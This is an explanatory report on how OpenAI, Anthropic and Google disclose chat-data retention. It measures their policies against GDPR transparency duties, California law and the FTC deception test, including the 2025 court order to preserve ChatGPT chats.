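# Disclosure by AI providers: data-retention policies, model cards and privacy dashboards as accountability tools

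## What AI services keep and where they say so

AI providers are companies that build AI models or run services on top of them. Their best-known products are chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A chat assistant runs on the provider's computers, so every question is sent there, and providers keep much of what they receive, partly to show users their old conversations and partly to catch abuse or train later models. Users see almost none of this and learn about it from the provider's own statements, or disclosures, which include privacy policies, help pages, documents about the models and account settings pages. Data protection law in Europe and privacy laws in several US states require some of these disclosures, and companies publish others by choice. A disclosure is useful to the extent that readers can work out from it what will happen to a given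 piece of data and someone can hold the company to it.

### One message and its copies

Suppose someone with a personal account uploads a blood-test report to a chatbot and asks what the numbers mean. According to the three companies' descriptions of their services in early December 2026, copies or traces of that message can end up in seven places.

Users can see their account history, the list of past conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays there until the user deletes it, whether or not it is archived. ChatGPT can also save uploaded files in a separate area (Library or Space), and deleting the chat does not delete the saved file. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists device identifiers, the model's "thinking steps" and the user's general area among the data the company collects. Before storing the location with the chat,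 Google broadens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

When a user deletes a conversation, it leaves the screen at once but stays on the company's systems while it awaits deletion. OpenAI and Anthropic both give 30 days as the normal limit, with exceptions for legal and security reasons; Anthropic's policy is in *How long do you store my data?* A legal hold, meaning a duty to keep data that may be evidence in a lawsuit, can suspend deletion. In 2025, after The New York Times sued OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company put these chats in a separate secure system that only a small legal and security team could open. The requirement to keep chats indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025,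 but OpenAI still held some from the preceding months when it last updated that page in October 2025.

Providers also screen messages for misuse and keep a log for the purpose, even when the user chooses a more private mode. OpenAI may keep a safety copy of a "temporary chat", which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days. Google stores Gemini chats for 72 hours even when the user has switched off the setting that saves them, partly to protect against a system failure. If Anthropic's automated checks flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the score from those checks for up to seven.

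The assistant may also keep a memory of short facts and preferences, which it draws from past chats and uses in later ones. After the blood-test question, an entry might read "is trying to lower cholesterol". That entry is new data, much shorter than the conversation and more useful to anyone interested in the user's health. Gemini users can read and edit a memory summary, and Google advises them to delete the original chat if they want Gemini to stop drawing on it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists deleting conversations and deleting memories as separate actions.

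Human reviewers also read some conversations. Google gives a subset of Gemini chats to reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, to rate the answers and suggest better ones. Before a contractor receives a chat, Google cuts its link to the user's account, which protects the user's privacy but also prevents the user from deleting that copy. Google gives this as its reason for keeping reviewed chats for up to three years, whatever the user later deletes. OpenAI may also send portions of content to outside firms for annotation, and it allows authorised staff to read chats for a short list of purposes, such as investigating abuse. A Gemini user who has switched off saving but sends feedback on an answer also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads.

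If the account's settings permit training use, the message can enter a training dataset, the text a company uses to build or adjust a model. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company first detaches the chat from the user's ID. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises to "reduce the amount of personal information" in such datasets. The resulting de-identified data no longer carries a name or an account link, but its content may still point to a person, for example by mentioning a rare condition and a small clinic.

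The seventh place is the trained model, which works differently from the other six. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly has the model predict the next word of a text, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Any one message shifts many weights by tiny amounts, and these shifts combine with those from an enormous quantity of other text, so the finished model has no separate entry for the blood test that anyone could find and erase. Deleting the message from the dataset changes what the next model will learn from but does not change the present one. To be certain of removing the message's influence, the company would have to train again without it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that turning training off stops future use of a user's data, but the data stay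 in models that already exist and in training that has already begun.

People disagree about how much this should worry the user. Anthropic is correct that models "do not store text like a database", but researchers have prompted language models into repeating passages of their training data word for word. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, treat this as one of five kinds of privacy incident, and they think it has received far too much of the field's attention. By their count, 92% of 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 dealt either with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. In many leaks, someone simply obtains the transcript. Their examples include the public links that exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. For the person with the blood test, the stored transcript is probably the larger danger,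 since anyone who obtains it can read all of it. The trace in the model is much harder to read, but it is the one thing the user can do nothing about.

### Consumer and business accounts

Most of these arrangements apply to personal accounts. Companies, schools and public bodies buy the same models on other terms, either as workspaces for their staff or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to the model and receive the answer. OpenAI excludes content it processes for these customers from its privacy policy and covers it in their contracts instead. Anthropic makes the same distinction in terms from European data protection law. The commercial customer is the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, and Anthropic is a "processor", which acts on the customer's behalf. Someone who types into a shop's help window that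 runs on Claude therefore has to read the shop's policy, and may not know that Anthropic is involved.

The contracts tend to be stricter than the consumer terms. OpenAI, for one, does not train on business content by default. The court order of 2025 also showed how much turned on the type of account, because it applied to some of OpenAI's products and not to others. This is how OpenAI described the position in June 2025:

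| Product | Who decides how long chats stay | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each member of the team | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The workspace's administrators | No |
| API | The business customer, apart from OpenAI's own 30-day logs | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Nobody, since OpenAI stores no prompts or answers | No |

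The order treated paying Plus and Pro subscribers like free users. Two other groups were exempt, for different reasons. The judge left out Enterprise customers. Customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing, were exempt because there was nothing to preserve, and no later ruling could have changed that for the chats already processed.

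However, a business account isn't necessarily safer for the person typing, because it can replace one possible reader with another. OpenAI warns that workspace administrators may be able to read members' content, so the employer who sets an employee's salary could also see that employee's question about a blood test.

The two sets of terms are also easy to confuse because the product names are often the same. Google (2026) publishes a separate privacy hub for business, education and public-sector customers that covers, among other things, the same Gemini app that private users have. If someone uses Gemini without signing in, only Google's general privacy policy applies, not the hub or the Gemini notice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, follows the consumer rules when the user signs in with a personal plan. Anthropic's July 2026 changes to its privacy policy applied only to personal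 accounts, according to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

### Four kinds of document

No company puts all of this in one place. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Jennifer King and her colleagues at Stanford University had to read 28 lengthy documents, an average of nearly five per company, to compare the privacy terms of six US developers.

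The privacy policy is the main legal statement of what personal data a company collects across its consumer services, how it uses and shares them, and what rights people have. It is written for all individual users, but legal requirements also shape it. OpenAI's US policy contains a table of data categories because some state laws require specific disclosures, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get a different version. Because one policy covers so many products, it has to be general, and its retention terms are often no more specific than "only as long as we need".

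A supplementary policy is a help page, notice or product policy that adds to the main one. It is written for users of a particular product, often to answer a specific question ("How long do you store my data?"), and contains much of the usable detail. Pages of this kind describe both Google's 72-hour store and the separately saved file in ChatGPT. Changes to these pages can also be harder to track. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its main policy, with links to every earlier version, while OpenAI's help page on chat retention shows only how many days ago the company last updated it.

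Model cards and system cards describe the model and contain little about any one user's data. A model card is a short public document on a model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report by the developer on tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. Most readers of both are researchers, policymakers and software developers choosing a model. The cards touch on privacy where they describe the training data. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers readers to the system cards for more about how the company developed its systems. The cards describe data sources by broad category, so users cannot learn from them whether their own chats were included.

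A privacy dashboard is a page in the user's account that shows stored data and lets the user change or delete it. Gemini's activity page is an example, and the privacy settings in Claude and ChatGPT serve part of the same purpose. Of these documents, only the dashboard concerns a single person's data or lets that person act on it. Gemini's page does not list everything Google keeps. When someone uses Gemini inside the Chrome browser, Google logs the content of web pages to the account for a time without showing it on the activity page. The page also omits the 72-hour copies and the reviewers' copies, so Google may still hold a user's data when the page is empty.

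### What accountability requires

Publishing these documents makes a company more open, but openness is not the same as accountability. The usual definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article in the *European Law Journal* by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the AI provider. The forum might be a user, a business customer, a data protection authority or a court, and these differ greatly in what they can do.

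Disclosure provides much or all of the explanation that accountability requires. Sometimes it also provides justification, as when Google tells European users its legal ground for each use of Gemini data. But a user who can send a privacy request still cannot use a help page to question the provider, or check the deletion queue to see whether a chat is gone. A user who finds the answer unsatisfactory can change a setting or leave. Writing about governments, Bovens notes that transparency gives a forum the information it needs but does not ensure that any forum will scrutinise the conduct.

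In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms and recorded the change in the public log, describing it as using people's chats "if you choose to allow us to". Stanford HAI described the same change as a quiet one, under which Anthropic would train on conversations by default unless users opted out. Outsiders read, questioned and judged the disclosure, but King's team could do no more than create bad publicity. A regulator or a court can compel answers and impose a penalty, provided that the company's statement is definite enough to compare with its conduct.

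## What an adequate disclosure must do

Legal standards for how specific a company's statements must be existed before chat assistants. European data protection law and a California statute both require companies to tell people how long they will keep personal data. US federal law imposes no such general duty, but it forbids companies to mislead consumers.

### The European duty to inform

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 12 requires companies to inform people in a form that is "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", using clear and plain language. Article 13 sets out what a company must tell people about data it collects directly from them, including everything a user types into a chatbot. Under Article 13(2)(a),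 the company must state, when it obtains the data, how long it will store them or, "if that is not possible", the criteria that determine the period.

A usable criterion lets readers work out a date from facts they know. "Until you close your account" does this, because users know whether they have closed their accounts. Readers can't get a date from "as long as necessary", because only the company decides what is necessary.

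In its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party rejected generic statements that a company will keep personal data as long as necessary for its legitimate purposes. The Working Party brought together Europe's national data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018. Its guidelines are not law, but they show how the authorities that enforce the GDPR understand it. Under the guidelines, a company must phrase the storage period so that people can assess, from their own situation, how long it will keep particular data. Where periods differ by kind of data or purpose, the company should give each one.

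The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines also give examples of good and poor wording about purposes. They class "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as poor because a reader cannot tell what the services are or how the data would help to develop them. In one of the good examples, a shop says it will keep a customer's shopping history and use details of past purchases to suggest other products, so the customer knows which data the shop will use and why. A chatbot provider could similarly state that it will use the text of a user's chats, without the account name, to train later versions of its assistant unless the user switches this off.

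The poor examples all begin "We may" and the good ones "We will". The regulators want companies to avoid qualifiers such as "may", "might", "some" and "often", and they expect a company that uses them to be able to show why it had to. A provider whose staff read a sample of chats could justify "may", because it does not know in advance whether they will read a particular one. But it could still state how it draws the sample or what share of chats the staff see, which would help users more than "may" alone.

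These details rest on the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what a company will do with their data. For complex, technical or unexpected uses, the Article 29 Working Party therefore wants companies to separately spell out the most important consequences. With a chatbot, these would surely include that a contractor may read the chat and that nobody can remove a message from a trained model. Italy's authority pursued OpenAI partly over what the company told people, and European authorities later chose the GDPR's information duties for their 2026 joint enforcement action.

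### Who has to be identifiable, and to whom

After collecting data, a company can make them harder to link to a person, for example by removing names from chats before passing them to a contractor. If the contractor cannot tell whose chats they are, must the company still tell users about the contractor? The Court of Justice of the European Union answered a version of this question in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about a failed bank.

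The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, wound up Banco Popular Español in June 2017. It then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to Deloitte, the auditing firm valuing the effects of the winding-up on them. The comments were pseudonymised, so a reader could not match them to the people who wrote them without further information. Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view.

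On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), describes three findings:

- An opinion expresses a person's thinking and so necessarily relates to its author. The Supervisor did not have to analyse the content or effects of the comments to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. On this point the court agreed with the General Court that a recipient with no means of identifying people may hold data that, for that recipient, are not personal.
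- The duty to inform belongs to the relationship between the person and the body that collects the data. A court must therefore ask whether the person was identifiable at the time of collection and from the collector's side.

The SRB thus owed the authors this information before any transfer, regardless of what Deloitte could find out. The court applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions and sent the case back to the General Court to finish. De Bandt, a Brussels law firm, considers that the findings also apply under the GDPR. It also notes that the duty exists to let people decide whether to hand over their data at all.

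It follows fairly directly that when European users type, Google must tell them about its contractors, even if the contractors hold no personal data because the chats they see are no longer linked to accounts. Google does tell users this. The same reasoning applies when a company removes names from chats before training on them. The finding on opinions also matters because people share many opinions with chatbots.

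The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their position in October 2026 and chose to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. A June draft of that position, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), contained amendments to fourteen GDPR articles. Parliament had not settled its position by late October, so negotiations with the Council could not begin.

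### The American rules

California's retention rule resembles the European one. Section 1798.100(a)(3) of the state's Civil Code (reproduced by the legal database Casemine) requires a business to state how long it intends to keep each category of personal information or, if that is not possible, the criteria it uses to determine the period. The business must do so at or before the point of collection, according to the law firm Troutman (2023). The category-by-category requirement is in California's statute, whereas in Europe it comes from guidelines.

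Under the same provision, the lawyer DiGiacomo explains, a business may keep the information only as long as "is reasonably necessary for that disclosed purpose". A company that discloses that it keeps data for ten years, when it needs the data for only a week, meets the duty to disclose but still breaks the law.

By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices without listing what companies must reveal. In a letter to a congressional committee chairman, the FTC (1983) condensed its past cases into a three-part test of deception. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the position of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the matter must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

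Suppose a provider promises to erase deleted chats within 30 days but keeps them for a year. The promise is false, and a reasonable user would believe it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it does not need to find a user who was actually misled, because the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead. A 30-day promise may also mislead if it omits an exception, such as a three-year retention period for chats that reviewers have read. The FTC considers the overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", and accurate text further down the page may not correct that impression, because reasonable people sometimes read only the headline.

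The FTC has a much harder case against a provider that says nothing about retention than against one that makes a deceptive statement. It does not regard every omission as deceptive, even where the missing information would help consumers, and it may need evidence of what consumers expected. Vague wording does not necessarily protect a company, however, because a seller is liable if reasonable consumers can take a statement in two ways and one of them is false.

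### Five criteria

A disclosure that serves the purposes of all these rules would be specific, complete, findable when the user decides, current and checkable.

A disclosure is specific if a reader can work out what will happen to a given piece of data. For retention, it has to state both the length of the period and the event that starts it. If a user creates a chat on 1 January and deletes it on 1 June, the period in "we keep chats for 30 days" could end on 31 January or 1 July.

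A disclosure is complete if it covers every copy, every exception and everyone who receives the data. A precise promise about the chat history is incomplete if the company also holds a safety log and a memory entry that the promise doesn't cover. The SRB's disclosure was incomplete because it left out one recipient. The Article 29 Working Party thinks companies should generally name the recipients, and that those giving only categories should indicate the recipients' activity, industry and location.

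Users also have to be able to find the information when they are deciding. European and California law both require notice when data is collected. The Article 29 Working Party wants an app's privacy notice to be no more than "two taps away" and to cover that app, not just the company in general. It also wants the full information to be available in one place, whereas King's team had to read 28 documents. Users make more than one decision, so a warning that feedback on a Gemini answer can include the last day's chats, for example, should appear beside the feedback button. The Working Party calls this a just-in-time notice.

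A current disclosure matches what the company does now and shows when it last changed. The Article 29 Working Party expects companies to announce substantive changes, such as a new purpose for using data, in a separate message well before they take effect, and to explain their likely impact. It says that telling users to check the policy regularly for updates is unfair. California also bars businesses from using sensitive information for a new, incompatible purpose without giving new notice.

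Checkability is the requirement that goes furthest beyond the legal texts. The GDPR obliges a company to be able to demonstrate its compliance, and the FTC compares claims with conduct, but neither gives the public a way to verify a retention period. At a minimum, a disclosure must be specific enough that evidence could prove it false. An inspector could refute a promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days by finding an ordinary one on day 45, but it is hard to imagine what finding would refute "we take reasonable steps to delete your data".

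These aims can conflict, especially completeness and ease of reading. The Article 29 Working Party acknowledges this and recommends layered notices. The first layer tells users the company's identity, its purposes for using their data and their rights, along with whatever has the most impact or could surprise them, and links to the rest. The layers must not contradict each other. Under the FTC's test, a reassuring first layer could be deceptive even if the linked page were accurate.

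### Three imaginary policies

Three hypothetical providers each publish about one sentence on retention. The first keeps conversations "as long as necessary to provide and improve our services". The second erases a conversation 30 days after the user deletes it, with four exceptions: a court order, a misuse flag (kept for two years from the flag), a human review (three years from the review) and feedback (five years from the day it is sent). The third keeps every conversation "for ever, including those you delete". The user with the blood-test report deletes that chat on 1 March.

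| | "As long as necessary" | 30 days, with four exceptions | "For ever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company erase the chat? | The user cannot tell | 31 March, unless an exception applies | Never |
| What could prove the statement false? | Almost nothing | An ordinary chat still on the system in April | Evidence that the company had erased a chat |
| Is the practice itself acceptable? | Nobody outside can judge | Probably, if each period has a good reason | Very doubtful |

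The 30-day policy is the best of these disclosures. It gives the criteria that determine how long a chat is kept, as the GDPR requires when a company cannot give a period, but like many real policies, it leaves the user without the facts to apply them. She knows whether she sent feedback, but probably not whether software flagged the chat or a reviewer read it. If she sent no feedback and no court steps in, she can conclude only that the chat will be deleted within about three years, and probably much sooner. The provider could fix this by telling her when a reviewer has read a chat, or by publishing the share of chats that each exception affects. If reviewers read one chat in a thousand, she could reasonably plan on 30 days. None of the rules above clearly requires a company to publish that share.

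Adequate disclosure and good conduct are different things. The "for ever" policy tells the user exactly what will happen, and it would probably pass the FTC's deception test. But the practice would be very hard to defend under the GDPR, which forbids companies to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purposes require, or under California's own limit. The company that says it keeps data "as long as necessary" may erase everything after a week, which would be excellent conduct, but its statement is useless. The Article 29 Working Party makes a related point, that a company needs a proper legal basis for using data however transparent it is.

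These sentences don't determine whether a policy is easy to find or current, which depends on where the company puts it and whether anyone updates it.

### Why companies should be specific

One can argue that, apart from what the law requires, providers owe users specific statements about what happens to their data. People need these facts to judge the risk of sharing their data. Only the provider has them, and it can state them at reasonable cost. A provider that stays vague therefore makes its users guess at what it could easily have told them. Each of these premises is open to challenge.

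An adequate disclosure must say how long data is kept. Most users can't estimate the chance of a leak from a retention period, but they can use it to compare risks. If the chance of a leak is small and about the same every month, a chat kept for three years is roughly 36 times as likely to leak as one kept for a month, whatever the exact monthly chance. That is enough to choose between two services, or to decide to cover the name on a blood test before uploading it.

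The more familiar objection is that almost nobody reads privacy policies. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated, based on the time a typical policy takes to read, that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. The estimate is old and covers the whole web, whereas someone choosing a chatbot has only a few companies to compare. But the objection still holds, and regulators accept it. The Article 29 Working Party assumes that most users will only glance at a notice of changes, and the FTC recognises that reasonable consumers often do not read everything they are shown.

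This is a good objection to long documents as a way of helping individuals decide, but a much weaker one to specific statements, because journalists, researchers, regulators and courts also read policies on users' behalf. When King's team criticised Anthropic's training default, people who had never opened the policy could learn about it. These readers depend on exact wording even more than users do. A reporter can write that a company has extended its retention period from 30 days to a year only if the company published both numbers, and a court cannot enforce a period that nobody stated. AI assistants can now save users most of the reading time, but they cannot extract a period that the company never wrote down.

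Relying on other readers has drawbacks. They concentrate on the large companies, so a small app built on someone else's model may never attract one. They also tend to arrive after the user has uploaded the blood test. A short notice at the moment of upload is still necessary, even if most people ignore it.

**Only the provider has this information.** Outsiders can learn some things without the company's help. Researchers have extracted memorised text from models, lawsuits force companies to produce documents, and people can ask for the information a company holds on them. Troutman notes that in California such a request can reach back to January 2022. But these methods mostly reveal what has already happened, often to one person. Someone deciding whether to upload a document needs to know what will happen to it, which depends on the company's plans.

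A provider may not know exactly how long it will keep users' data, because copies spread into backups and to contractors, and some events are beyond its control. Early in 2024, OpenAI could not have told users that a judge would suspend its deletions the following year, but it could have told them that a lawsuit might, and that the 30-day limit would not hold if that happened. If the provider is uncertain because nobody has worked out how long a backup lasts, it should find out. Users cannot do this, and the provider will need the answer anyway when someone asks it to erase their data.

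**Publishing exact retention periods takes little work.** Software that deletes chats on a schedule needs a number, so someone at the company has already chosen one, and publishing it takes a sentence. Google and Anthropic publish several such numbers, which suggests that this is manageable at least for large firms. The best practical case for vagueness is probably that AI products change quickly, so exact numbers may be out of date by the time anyone reads them, while broad wording stays true for longer and needs fewer corrections. But when a retention period changes, the company can update the sentence and date it. Frequent changes make a public log like Anthropic's more useful, since a user who uploaded something in spring needs to know which terms applied then.

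Constant notices would tire people out, a problem the Article 29 Working Party calls "information fatigue". It therefore requires notices only for substantive changes, so a provider need not email users about a corrected spelling mistake. Some details should also stay private. Publishing exactly what triggers misuse checks would help people evade them, but a provider can say that it keeps flagged chats for two years without describing the triggers.

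The largest drawback of a specific disclosure may be the legal risk to the company. It is much harder to catch a company breaking its word when it says it "may retain certain data" than when it promises to keep data for only 30 days. Where the FTC's test is the only rule, a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend the vaguer wording. The GDPR and California's statute, if enforced, remove much of that advantage by requiring companies to disclose the retention period.

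## How long conversations are kept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish exact retention periods, which gives them less legal protection than vague wording would. These periods are still easy to misread. The most common one, "deleted within 30 days", is of little use to readers who don't know which data the company deletes, when the 30 days begin, what other copies exist or what can stop the deletion.

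### The parts of a retention period

OpenAI's 30-day period applies to chats that the user has deleted, and files have separate rules. According to OpenAI's retention page, last updated around early November 2026, a file uploaded as background knowledge for a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT adapted by a user to one task) stays until someone deletes the GPT. A file in a project stays until someone deletes the file or the project. Google keeps some data, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until that person deletes their whole Google account.

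On a personal account, Anthropic's 30-day retention period starts when the user deletes a chat, so a chat that nobody deletes has no end date. For businesses that use Claude through the API, the 30 days start when Anthropic receives the prompt or generates the answer, and deletion is automatic, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If a user has allowed training on their chats, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, but only of chats started or resumed after the user turned the setting on. Adding one line to an old conversation therefore brings it under the five-year rule, which the user may not notice.

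When companies disclose how long they keep data, backups are the copies they most often leave out. According to Google's general retention policy, when someone deletes data from a Google account, the company generally takes about two months to remove it completely from its servers. That often includes up to a month in which Google can recover data deleted by mistake. Encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months, though Google does not state when that period begins.

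These figures suggest that Google deletes chats more slowly than its competitors, but the real difference may be smaller. OpenAI's retention page mentions backups only for saved files, which may stay in backups for up to 30 additional days. Anthropic promises to delete chats from its "back-end storage systems" within 30 days and does not mention backups. If either company's backups last longer than 30 days, Google's figure is higher partly because Google discloses more, and users who choose the service with the shortest published period would be penalising it for that.

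All three companies make exceptions for security and the law, but some are broader than others. OpenAI's covers "security or legal obligations". Anthropic may also keep chats "to resolve disputes", which is broader because a company can have a dispute without a legal duty to keep the evidence. Google's covers "legitimate business or legal purposes", and its examples include fraud prevention and bookkeeping. OpenAI also makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and disconnected from the account, and its retention page contains no end date for those copies.

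### One question in three assistants

Suppose a woman types the same question about her blood test into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 1 December 2026, using personal accounts, and deletes all three chats on 8 December. The table shows how long each company could keep the text under its published retention periods. Where a company does not specify when a period starts, the count runs from the deletion.

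| What happened | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training off, nothing else | 7 January 2027 | 7 January 2027 | 4 December 2026; about February 2027 under the settings Google announced in November |
| Training on, nothing else | 7 January 2027 | 7 January 2027 for the chat; perhaps December 2031 for a de-identified copy | About 8 February 2027; perhaps June 2027 in backups |
| She rated an answer | No separate period on the retention page | December 2031 | Up to December 2029 |
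| A safety system flagged the chat | Longer if security requires it, with no period on the retention page | Up to December 2028 for the text and December 2033 for the safety score | No separate period, but up to December 2029 if a reviewer reads it |
| A human reviewer read the chat | No separate period on the retention page | No separate period on the retention page | Up to December 2029 |

The ChatGPT dates do not apply to a chat that OpenAI de-identified before the user deleted it. The help page does not connect this exception with the training setting, so a user cannot tell whether the exception still applies when training is off. The gaps in the ChatGPT column reflect only that page, and OpenAI's other documents may fill them.

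The date for Claude is uncertain because Anthropic does not state whether deleting a chat also removes its de-identified copy. It promises that a chat the user deletes will not train future models, but it could meet that promise by erasing the copy or by keeping it without using it. Either way, Anthropic needs some way to match a deleted chat with its copy, or it has to wait before cutting the link between them. If Anthropic said whether and when it erases the copy, that would remove nearly five years of uncertainty from the table.

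With Gemini, the date depends on a setting that is about to change. Until November 2026 a single switch, Keep activity, controlled both whether Gemini saved chats to the user's account and whether Google trained on them. With the switch off, Google kept chats for 72 hours, so in the example nothing would be left to delete on 8 December. With the switch on, Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or never. The 18-month default affects people who never delete their chats, not someone who deletes a chat after a week. ChatGPT and Claude keep a personal account's saved chats until the user removes them.

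*Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 17 November that new settings let people keep their history while refusing training. When history is off, Google will keep chats for around two months, about twenty times as long as before. *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google's training pipeline* (Bonggolto, 2026) also presents the change as a gain in control. It does give more control to people who want both their history and a say over training, but those who turned saving off to leave as little as possible with Google will have their chats stored for longer.

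Both headlines describe the option as available now, although McNeal writes that it will roll out "in the coming weeks". During those weeks, two users with the same app may be under different rules. Google's help pages still listed the 72-hour period on 8 November and did not distinguish between free and paying users, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). To tell which period applies to a particular chat, a user therefore needs to know the date the new settings reached her account.

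### Feedback

Rating an answer is probably the easiest way for a user to extend storage by years. On Claude, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon extends it from 30 days to five years. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, allows the company to store "the entire related conversation". Someone who gives a thumbs-down to the last answer in a long chat about her health therefore also submits everything she wrote before it.

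On a help page from October 2025, Anthropic listed what it stores when a user gives a rating, including the user's custom styles and preferences. The list excluded raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user had copied it into the conversation. Anthropic unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and may use it for training. A person who has turned training off can therefore still allow a whole conversation to be used for training by clicking a rating.

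In mid-2024 Anthropic kept feedback for ten years. In 2025 it reduced this to five years, the same period it introduced that year for chats that users allow it to train on.

Google keeps reviewed feedback and the attached conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user has switched saving off. It explains that people have to read feedback to identify and report problems, and that the law sometimes requires this. Companies have a good reason to keep a conversation until they have diagnosed a bad answer, because they need to see the question, but diagnosis should rarely take years. Anthropic does not explain on its retention page why it needs five years.

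### The preservation order of 2025

On 13 May 2025, the exception for legal duties began to apply to most ChatGPT users, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and ChatGPT's answers to users were possible evidence. Deleted chats still disappeared from users' screens, but OpenAI now kept copies of them under legal hold, along with copies of temporary chats, which users had expected to be deleted.

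OpenAI publicly called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and argued that the plaintiffs were only speculating that the chats might support their case. It asked the magistrate judge to reconsider, and at a hearing on 27 May the court clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place. He pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal process. On this view, the order broke no promise to users, because they had accepted that exception.

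OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. It went on storing some chats from April to September because the publishers were still demanding a particular set of data from those months. It no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. As of 22 October, it had not handed the stored data to the publishers or the court, and it gave no date for erasing the data. This account comes from OpenAI, a party to the case, and in 2026 the plaintiffs made their own claims about the stored logs.

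The May order led OpenAI to hold data from April, probably because OpenAI waits 30 days before deleting chats. A chat that a user deleted on 20 April would still have been on OpenAI's systems on 13 May, when the court stopped the process. If so, the order covered chats that users had deleted before it was issued. Waiting periods like this protect users against accidental deletion and give companies time to clear their systems, but they also mean that a court can order the data kept.

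### Whether "unless legally required" was enough

In June 2025 OpenAI said it normally deleted chats from Free, Plus and Pro accounts within 30 days, unless it had to keep them "for legal or security reasons". For business products the exception read "unless we are legally required to retain them". Both statements were true throughout the case, and every company has to obey court orders. Judge Stein's point about the user agreement is hard to rebut on the question of whether OpenAI had permission to keep the chats.

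Users, however, may not have been able to work out what would happen to their data. Most people who read "unless legally required" would probably think of the police asking for a suspect's messages, or of a lawsuit they were involved in. Few would expect a dispute between a newspaper and a software company to suspend deletion for almost every personal account. The wording sets no limit on how many people's chats can be kept or for how long.

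A warning that a lawsuit might suspend deletion would therefore have needed to say that an order could cover people unconnected to the case. Someone with a sensitive question might then have left out her name or asked a doctor instead.

The wording became a larger problem after the court order. From 13 May OpenAI knew that it could not delete most personal chats within 30 days, so the exception had become the normal case. A user who read only the general promise would have been misled. OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June, 23 days after the order. That page was good because it listed the affected products, described who could open the stored chats and admitted that there was no known end date. But users would look for it only if they already knew about the lawsuit. People deleting chats needed a dated notice beside the delete button, or at least on the help page about retention.

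OpenAI's current exception, from about November 2026, is hardly different from the old one: the company may keep a deleted chat when it "must retain it longer for security or legal obligations". OpenAI does not mention on the page that such an obligation once covered most accounts, or state whether one is in force now. Google and Anthropic could face a similar order, and they do not describe that possibility on their pages either. Even without knowing when a lawsuit will end, a company can publish a line such as "As of 1 December 2026, no court order is delaying the deletion of consumer chats" and change it the day it stops being true.

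### Zero data retention

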